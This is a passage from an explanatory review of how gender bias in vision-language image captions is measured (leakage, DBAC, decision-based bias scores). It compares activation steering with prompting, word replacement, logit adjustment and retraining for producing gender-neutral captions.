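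LIBRA also made gendered words more common in captions of photographs where gender is unclear. When Lin and colleagues applied it, the share of these captions with a gendered word rose from 36 to 64 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 16 to 69 percent for LLaVA-NeXT. This is probably because LIBRA learned from captions that all contained a gendered word. A low leakage score therefore does not guarantee a low reveal rate, or vice versa.

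### Which way does the bias run?

LIC and LIBRA date from before most of today's vision-language models. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) introduces a newer measure, DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning). If a model writes "a woman holding a knife", it may have predicted the woman from the knife or the knife from the woman. LIC gives one number for both, whereas DBAC scores each direction separately. Separate scores would help someone decide which photographs to add to the training data.

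For the direction from gender to objects, a classifier again guesses the gender from a caption whose gendered words are hidden. Its accuracy $Q$ is then weighted by how common the object is:

$$\omega = Q \cdot \frac{P(\text{object})}{P(\text{gender})}, \qquad \text{DBAC} = \frac{\omega_{\text{model}} - \omega_{\text{human}}}{\omega_{\text{model}} + \omega_{\text{human}}}$$

$P(\text{object})$ is the share of captions that mention the object, and $P(\text{gender})$ is the share of photographs that show that gender. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model amplifies the bias. For the other direction, the classifier guesses the objects with the object words hidden.

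Nair and colleagues also match the vocabularies differently. LIC blanks out any word that the model never uses, but they replace it with the closest word that the model does use, such as "chair" for "seat". This keeps "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" distinct, whereas LIC might reduce both to "changing a ___".

Their most relevant experiment for neutral captions put all the bias into the verbs. They selected human captions about beds, frisbees and umbrellas, with equal numbers of men and women for each object. For beds, 30 of the 50 men were lying and 20 were sitting, and the numbers were reversed for women. Three more sets increased the imbalance, up to 45 against 5. Two older measures that only count how often genders and objects appear together found no bias in any set. The score behind DBAC, where 0.5 means no bias, rose steadily from 0.64 to 0.89 as the imbalance grew. The score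 behind LIC was also above 0.5 for every set, but it didn't rise steadily.

DBAC confirms the earlier finding about Equalizer. With scores multiplied by 100, Equalizer scored 25.5 from objects to gender, slightly better than NIC's 27.4, but −8.9 from gender to objects, compared with NIC's −43.7. All 13 models compared had negative scores from gender to objects. LLaVA's was the lowest, at −76, which seems to suggest that its descriptions of men and women differ much less than people's do.

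I would be careful with that reading, because the score also falls when a model mentions an object less often. Suppose a classifier guesses gender correctly from 80 percent of a model's captions and 70 percent of the human ones, but the model mentions knives half as often as people do. The two values of $\omega$ are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.7, and DBAC is −0.27. This suggests less bias even though the model's captions reveal more about gender. LLaVA also wasn't trained on COCO's captions, so its score measures a difference from them, not amplification.

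Neutral captions would also cause a problem when measuring bias from objects to gender. If the formula for this direction mirrors the one above, it includes the share of captions that mention a gender. Steering toward "person" reduces this share almost by definition, so the score would improve regardless of what happened to the other words.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures this direction in another way, by covering an object in the photograph and checking how the probabilities of male and female words change. In nine of ten captioning models, ties were among the 20 objects (out of 79) that pushed captions most strongly toward male words. Cakes were among the 20 strongest for female words in seven models. An object would make such a list in two or three models by chance, so the result for ties is convincing. But the method skips captions without gendered words,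 so it can't be used on successfully steered captions.

### From wording to decisions

A model can also treat men and women differently without describing either. A blind user might ask which of two people is the doctor, and the model might answer "the one on the left". Caption scores don't reliably predict such choices. Xiang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-vision's gender error rates for men and women differed by only 0.09 points when it captioned COCO photographs. When it had to choose between "his" and "her" in sentences about people at work, the gap was 13 points in one set of photographs and 36 in another.

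Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, steer the decision itself. Their method, Direct Steering Optimization, was developed mainly at Apple and appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. The model sees a man and a woman with the same occupation and has to say which one is, for example, the doctor. Since both are, it should choose each of them half the time. For each occupation $o$, the gap $\Delta(o)$ is the share of choices that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it. The bias score averages the size of the gap over all occupations:

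$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} |\Delta(o)|$$

The bias score uses the absolute value of each gap so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. If a model picks the man 80 percent of the time for both "doctor" and "nurse", the gaps are 60 and −60 points. Their plain average is 0, but the bias score is 60.

DSO changes an activation $h$ by rescaling and shifting its individual numbers:

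$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a \odot h + b)$$

The vector $a$ holds the rescaling factors and $b$ the shifts, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The steering strength α, which Paes and colleagues write as λ, can be set anywhere from 0 to 1 while the model is in use. They look for the $a$ and $b$ that solve

$$\min_{a,b}\; \text{Bias} + \mu\,(\lVert a \rVert_1 + \lVert b \rVert_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\text{steered} \,\Vert\, \text{original}) \le \delta$$

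The term with $\mu$ favours edits that change few numbers. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the steered model's output probabilities drift from the original's, and $\delta$ is the most drift allowed. The search uses reinforcement learning on 600 examples. A choice loses a point if it follows the model's current tendency for that occupation and gains a point if it goes against that tendency.

However, according to the appendix, Paes and colleagues didn't enforce the limit on drift in training, because bias kept falling as the drift grew. Users have to limit the drift themselves by lowering α.

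The comparison includes two other steering methods, CAA and ITI. CAA is the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues. ITI (inference-time intervention) shifts the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that mix information between positions. The table shows each model's bias score and how often it picked the right person when the two people had different occupations. "Moderate" is a strength between 0.2 and 0.8 that Paes and colleagues chose for each model to preserve its score on MMMU, a general test with images.

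| Model | Original | CAA | ITI | DSO, moderate | DSO, full | Accuracy: original → moderate → full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 95.7% → 95.1% → 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 15.4 | 8.7 | 96.5% → 95.7% → 80.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 23.5 | 10.7 | 92.4% → 90.5% → 82.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 95.4% → 95.9% → 95.4% |
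| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.2 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 24.6 | 23.4 | 94.8% → 94.2% → 88.0% |

DSO at full strength had the lowest bias in every model, while CAA increased bias in four of the five. A single vector from stereotypical to counter-stereotypical choices can push some occupations past balance. In Gemma-3-12B, CAA cut the overall tendency toward stereotypes from 18.3 to 8.2 points but increased the bias within occupations. DSO had an advantage because it was trained on the same quantity that the test measures, so the result mainly supports optimizing for the goal directly.

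Steering at full strength can reduce accuracy. On a second dataset, GenderBias-VL, it lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy in the clear cases from 96.8 to 72.5 percent, although the model's MMMU score didn't fall. A model that chose at random would have no bias and an accuracy of 50 percent, so the drop suggests that some of the balance came from guessing. In a text-only version of the test, the bias of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 60.4 to 5.9, but the model also answered "don't know" to 46 percent of the clear questions, up from 14. An even split also isn't ideal for the blind user, because if both people are doctors, the model should say so.

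### Have these tests been run on neutral captions?

No published study seems to have run the leakage test, DBAC or a DSO-style decision test on captions steered toward neutral words. Khayatan and colleagues report conversion counts and sample captions. Lin and colleagues report the share of captions with gendered words and two quality scores, and Ratzlaff and colleagues add a comparison of sentiment between racial groups.

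The leakage test would be easy to adapt by using the marker to replace "person" and "child" as well as the gendered words. Otherwise, if steering converted more words for men than for women, "person" would itself be a clue to gender. Once all these words are hidden, an unsteered caption looks the same as one in which a program has swapped "man" for "person", so any change in the score after steering must come from the other words.

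If the score stayed the same, steering would have neutralized the noun but left the rest of the description as gendered as before. A higher score would mean that the remaining words made gender easier to predict, perhaps because of role nouns such as "baseball player", which Hirota and colleagues' classifier associated with men. A lower score would be an improvement only if the captions kept their detail. Fine-grained steering sometimes removes mentions of clothing, and omitting a dress or a tie would lower the score simply by removing detail.

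The matched synthetic pictures in SocialCounterfactuals would give a cleaner result than COCO. If a classifier could still predict gender from the captions better than chance, it would be detecting differences in how the model describes men and women. The same pictures could show whether steering toward "person" also changes whom the model picks as the doctor. If the captions became neutral but these choices stayed as lopsided as before, the model would still be using gender to choose.

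## Does steering do better than prompting, rewriting or retraining?

Most of the results so far compare a steered model with the same model unsteered, or one kind of steering with another. But there are simpler ways to get "a person" instead of "a man", such as asking the model for neutral wording, replacing words in the finished caption, lowering the scores of gendered words as the model writes, or training it on neutral captions. Steering is only worth using if it does something these methods can't, or does the same thing with less damage.

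### Asking for neutral wording

The easiest option is to add a line to the prompt, such as "Describe people without mentioning their gender". This works on any model that accepts instructions, including closed ones. The user can add exceptions in plain words, such as naming the gender when the photograph shows it clearly.

The best counts of how well models follow a request for neutral wording come from text-only models. You et al. asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to rewrite sentences in a neutral form and avoid gendered terms. In their larger dataset, two thirds of the original sentences had a gendered noun and at least one matching pronoun. With the request alone, Llama's rewrites averaged 0.05 gendered terms per sentence and Qwen's averaged 0.17.

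Their main subject is a second step inside the model. They look for neurons (single units within a layer) that respond mostly to masculine, feminine or neutral sentences. One of their three measures is

$$d_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_g$ is a neuron's average activity on sentences of category $g$, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the other two categories, and $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2$ are the variances. To get neutral text, the program switches off the masculine and feminine neurons while the model follows the same prompt as before.

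For neutral text, masking after the prompt removed only 0.01 more gendered terms per sentence at most, in both models and both datasets. The two human readers judged that 85 and 87 percent of sentences had the intended form with the prompt alone, compared with well over 90 percent after masking. But their sample also included rewrites into masculine and feminine forms, where the prompt left more to fix. With the prompt alone, Llama still used 0.38 masculine terms per sentence when the target was feminine.

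Masking can also damage a sentence that the prompt alone handles well. With the prompt alone, "The fireman rescued the child and carried him to safety" became "The firefighter rescued the child and carried them to safety", but with masking it became "The firefighter rescued the child escape and ensured their safety".

Captioning a photograph is harder than editing a sentence, so a captioning model may comply less often. Some evidence suggests that information about gender in a prompt affects what vision-language models write. In *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*, Jung, Chai and Wang (2026) ran a classifier on each photograph and added the predicted gender to the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 then named the wrong gender in 10.9 percent of its descriptions, up from 6.1 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL in 3.4 percent, up from 2.1. They think the models followed the classifier's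 wrong labels. If so, a request to leave gender out would probably have an effect too, but they didn't test one.

### Prompting against steering on other tasks

The largest comparison of prompting and steering also concerns text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two sizes of the model Gemma 2 work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

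$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so a method can't win by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" forever.

Prompting scored 0.894 on average. Steering with a difference between averages, which uses the same arithmetic as coarse steering, averaged 0.239, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept. The best steering method, which learns its vector by training, reached 0.543. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on a model with two billion parameters to 1.07 on one with nine billion, while steering with a difference between averages stayed at 0.24.

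I wouldn't assume the same gap for captions. Adding a mention of a bridge to a recipe is a much bigger change than replacing "man" with "person", and the prompts came from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. *AxBench* is also a poor guide to side effects because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it checks for them only through instruction following and fluency. A caption that no longer mentions a person's red jacket could get full marks on both.

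Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose sparse autoencoder features and tuned the strength for each one. Their scores came close to those of LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining, but fell short of prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering that affects some tokens more strongly than others, and trains a steering method to imitate this. The trained method compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench*, but prompting remains better for complex instructions.

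Whether steering does better also depends on the behavior being steered. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for a prompted Llama model. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for the prompted model. The paper's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but struggles to supply knowledge. Writing "person" needs no new knowledge, so gender wording may be one of the easier cases for steering.

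### Replacing words in the finished caption

A program can also edit the model's output without changing the model. In the caption "A man feeds his dog", replacing only "man" with "person" gives "A person feeds his dog", which still reveals the gender. The program also has to change "his" to "their". The verb can stay because "a person" is singular, but other captions need more than a list of word pairs.

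| Caption | After simple replacement | What the program also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| He feeds his dog | They feeds their dog | "They" takes "feed" |
| A woman feeds her dog | A person feeds them dog | This "her" means "their" |
| A man feeds her | A person feeds their | This "her" means "them" |
| A man and a woman feed a dog | A person and a person feed a dog | "Two people" reads better |
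| A man sits on a queen bed | A person sits on a monarch bed | "Queen" is a mattress size here |

A program that labels each word's grammatical role can handle most of these. Older research often skipped this step. In *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava and Forsyth replaced gendered pronouns with "it" and "its", which produced "a person is taking a picture of itself in the mirror".

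The other option is to have a language model rewrite the captions. You and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to neutralize gendered sentences for one of their datasets. Their best prompt was right on 96 percent of 100 sentences they had labelled by hand, and most of the errors were needless word changes. A language model can handle "her" and "queen bed", but it may also change wording it wasn't asked to change. In another of their examples, the prompt alone changed "The chairwoman announced her decision" to "The chair announced the decision", so readers can no longer tell whose decision it was.

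A fixed rule runs after the model has finished and changes only the words on its list, so it can't alter the rest of the caption. It keeps the jacket in "A man in a red jacket is skiing", whereas fine-grained steering dropped it.

Rewriting a finished caption also keeps the model's other mistakes. Bhargava and Forsyth show three captions from an older captioner that begin "a man in a suit and tie", although the photographs show neither a suit nor a tie. In the training captions, "suit" follows "a man in a" in 433 of 2,658 cases, and the model had apparently learned the phrase. Replacing "man" with "person" afterwards leaves the suit in the caption. Preventing that mistake requires intervening before the model writes it.

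### Changing the word scores

A block list is the simplest way to do this. It sets the scores of gendered words so low that the model can't choose them. In the first example, where the caption begins with "a", "man" had a probability of 55 percent and "person" 25 percent. With "man" blocked, "person" rises to 25/45, or 56 percent. The model then writes the rest of the caption to follow "a person".

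A block list of gendered words has to be thorough. In *Fairness in AI Systems*, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2018) removed "man" and "woman" from a captioner's training data, and the words "male" and "female" began to appear in its captions. Blocking only "man" and "woman" could well have the same effect. A block list may also block unrelated words, since a model that builds "mannequin" from pieces may start with "man".

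Adaptive Logit Adjustment (ALA), the method of Jung and colleagues, changes the scores only when it finds a reason to. ("Logit" is the technical term for a word's score before softmax.) The model first picks its next word as usual. If the word carries little gender information, the program keeps it. Otherwise the program adjusts the scores and picks again:

$$z_i' = z_i - \lambda\,(t - s)\,\beta_i$$

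Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength. A text classifier gives $t$, which measures how male or female the caption reads so far, from −1 to 1. An image classifier gives $s$, the same measure for the photograph. The program computes $\beta_i$ once, in advance, to measure how strongly token $i$ itself signals gender.

This version is meant to make the caption's gender match the photograph. A neutral version ignores the photograph and penalizes every gendered token:

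$$z_i' = z_i - \lambda\,|t|\,|\beta_i|$$

Suppose positive numbers mean male, the strength is 2, and the model is about to write "man", so $t$ is 0.9. Let $\beta$ be 0.8 for "man", −0.8 for "woman" and 0 for "person". The two versions give the following results for invented starting scores.

| Version and photograph | "man" | "woman" | "person" | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | man |
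| Matching, clearly a man (s = 0.9) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | man |
| Matching, clearly a woman (s = −0.9) | −0.68 | 3.38 | 1.4 | woman |
| Matching, gender unclear (s = 0) | 0.76 | 1.94 | 1.4 | woman |
| Neutral | 0.76 | −0.94 | 1.4 | person |

The fourth row is a problem because the matching version can replace one guess with the opposite guess when the photograph is unclear. Jung and colleagues expect this version to become neutral in that case, since $s$ is close to zero, but the formula raises "woman" by as much as it lowers "man". Someone who wants selective neutral wording would have to switch to the neutral formula for unclear photographs.

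They tested both versions on 10,780 COCO photographs with two older captioners. The combined score in the table adds the gap between men and women to the overall error rate. METEOR is the caption quality score, with neutral references allowed.

| Captioner | Version | Wrong gender | Combined score | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-CAP | unadjusted | 2.00% | 2.91 | 34.51 |
| CLIP-CAP | matching | 1.97% | 2.34 | 34.37 |
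| CLIP-CAP | neutral | 1.99% | 2.42 | 34.47 |
| BLIP | unadjusted | 1.38% | 2.52 | 25.84 |
| BLIP | matching | 1.37% | 2.30 | 25.57 |
| BLIP | neutral | 0.91% | 1.69 | 25.56 |

Caption quality and most of the error rates hardly changed, and the margins on the combined scores are around half a point. The neutral version's result on CLIP-CAP is odd because a neutral caption counts as correct, so the errors should have nearly disappeared if the method had removed most gendered words. In one sample caption, the neutral version replaced one gendered word with another, changing "A man cutting up a piece of meat" to "A woman cutting up a piece of meat". With BLIP, it changed "a woman sitting on a bench looking at her phone" to "a person sitting on a bench looking at a cell", which keeps the scene intact.

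Stronger steering reduces misgendering. In PaliGemma's longer descriptions of 15,623 photographs, the number of misgendered people fell from 695 to 441 at a strength of 10 and to 30 at a strength of 100. There is no quality score for those settings, and very high strengths harmed the output in other tests. ALA added only 1.2 percent to the running time. Jung and colleagues left activation steering out of their comparison because it needs gradients that were too demanding for their hardware. PARzero does need them, but coarse and fine-grained steering do not.

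### Retraining the model

Retraining changes the model's weights, so its behavior changes without any further intervention when it runs. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, measured gender bias in 22 open models and tried to reduce it in five. As in the tests of DeBiasLens, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a pictured person's traits, skills and occupation. The bias score is the share of these attributes for which a model's answers differ significantly between men and women.

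For retraining, they pushed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" toward one half each:

$$L = |p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|$$

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights in the language model's layers. LoRA trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so users can switch it off. Prompt tuning learns 20 artificial tokens that go in front of every question. Pruning deletes parts of the model that affect bias but have little effect on other tasks. The debiasing prompt was an ordinary sentence, such as a reminder not to judge people by their gender or race. The last two columns show the change on two general tests of image understanding.

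| Method (average of five models) | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Debiasing prompt | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −10.9% | −2.5% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −59.2% | −57.0% |
| Pruning 10 percent | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −35.4% | −16.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −24.0% | −17.1% |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −9.6% | −13.6% |

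Girrbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the best balance, with LoRA as the more cautious choice. That seems right for these methods, though a loss of 10 to 24 percent on MMBench is large, and fine-tuning made LLaVA-1.5-13B more biased. They didn't test steering. Their training also targets undecided answers about a stranger's character, which may have no effect on whether a model writes "a man".

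The natural way to retrain a captioner for neutral wording is to use captions with the gendered words replaced. Bhargava and Forsyth did this in 2019 and compared the result with the same captioner trained normally, applying the same replacement rules to the second captioner's output. They scored both against neutralized human captions, which directly tests retraining against rewriting on the same photographs. The CIDEr scores are multiplied by 100.

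| Photographs | Rewritten afterwards | Trained on neutral captions |
|---|---|---|
| All test photographs (5,000) | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| One person (1,942) | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| No people (2,441) | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Women in settings typical of men (113) | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Men in settings typical of women (69) | 73.3 | 86.2 |

Retraining made almost no difference overall, but it did clearly better on unusual photographs, such as a woman with a snowboard or a man knitting. If a model never learned the word "man", that word can't make it more likely to mention a suit and tie. The size of the gain is uncertain because those two groups of photographs are small and the captioning model is old.

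Retraining also changed captions that had nothing to do with gender. For one photograph, the neutral captioner described donuts on a table, while the ordinary one described white and blue flowers. The filter that Yang and Ghosh trained for BLIP had a similar advantage over word replacement, but it also changed words that weren't gendered.

### Writing a neutral caption first and adding gender later

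Bhargava and Forsyth used their neutral captioner as the first half of a larger system. A separate classifier uses only the part of the photograph that contains the person, and labels them "male", "female" or "indeterminate". The system then changes "person" in the caption to "man" or "woman", or leaves it if the label is "indeterminate". The choice of gender therefore can't depend on the surroundings or affect the rest of the caption.

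The classifier has to be accurate. Aggarwal and Bhargava had tried this a year earlier with a well-known gender classifier, which was right only about half the time on COCO photographs. The 2019 classifier, trained on COCO itself, was right for 83 percent of women, compared with 66 percent for the ordinary captioner, and for about 86 percent of men, the same as the captioner. It did badly on people whose gender was unclear. It called 48 of these 133 people male and 22 female, so more than half got a gendered word.

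These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the classifier used human-drawn outlines of each person. On the whole test set, the final captions scored slightly lower than the ordinary captioner's (89.3 against 90.2), but on the unusual photographs they scored higher, with 84.2 against 76.8 for women and 82.7 against 70.5 for men.

The design still has an advantage the other methods lack, because it adds gender in a separate step. A publisher can leave out that step, or take the gender from a person's own biography instead of using the classifier.

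### The options side by side

Steering requires access to the model's activations, so people who use a closed model through a website or a paid interface can't steer it. The evidence column refers to neutral wording in captions.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | How adjustable | Risk to other details | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the prompt | almost none | exceptions in plain words, no dial | unknown, since the model writes a new caption | good counts for text models, little for captions |
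| Replacement rule | the finished caption | almost none | word by word, blind to the photograph | grammar slips only | tested on older captioners |
| Rewriting by a language model | the finished caption | one more model call | as for a prompt | may rephrase or drop details | small checks on text |
| Block list or ALA | the word scores; ALA also needs two classifiers | about 1 percent more time for ALA | list or strength | low in the sample captions | gender errors on COCO, no count of neutral words |
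| Steering | the activations | a few hundred examples, no training | strength, layer and tokens | dropped clothing in several sample captions | conversion counts for three models, no quality scores |
| Retraining | the weights and training data | hours of computing or more | low, though LoRA can be switched off | can change any caption | older captioners; newer models only on yes/no questions |
| Neutral caption plus classifier | as for retraining, plus a way to find people | two models to train | high, since the gender step is separate | as for retraining | one older captioner |

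### Has anyone compared them on the same captions?

No published study seems to have tested coarse or fine-grained steering against a plain request for neutral wording, or against a replacement rule, on the same captions. The closest is the BioPro study, in which Lin and colleagues compared BioPro with other methods, including a prompt that told LLaVA not to use a gendered subject when the photograph leaves gender unclear. But BioPro removes a projection and adds no vector, and the comparison didn't include a replacement rule. Ratzlaff and colleagues compared projection removal with prompts that ask a model to correct its own bias, and found that which method did better depended on who did the counting.

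There is no evidence that steering is the better way to get neutral captions, and the published conversion counts can't provide it. Even in LLaVA, its best case, fine-grained steering left a fifth of the gendered terms in place. A rule that replaces the same eight gendered words would convert all of them in any model's captions, in a fraction of a second.

Steering is worth using only if it produces better captions than that rule does. It might, because a steered model could write "a skier", which is more informative than "a person", and a model that writes "a person" itself can choose the pronouns and verbs to match. Steering might also help with small models that ignore a request for neutral wording, or work best combined with such a request, as it did for the ambiguous questions in AmbiSteer. A simple test would be to caption the same photographs with a prompt, with a replacement rule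 and with steering, then have people compare the captions without knowing which method produced each one.
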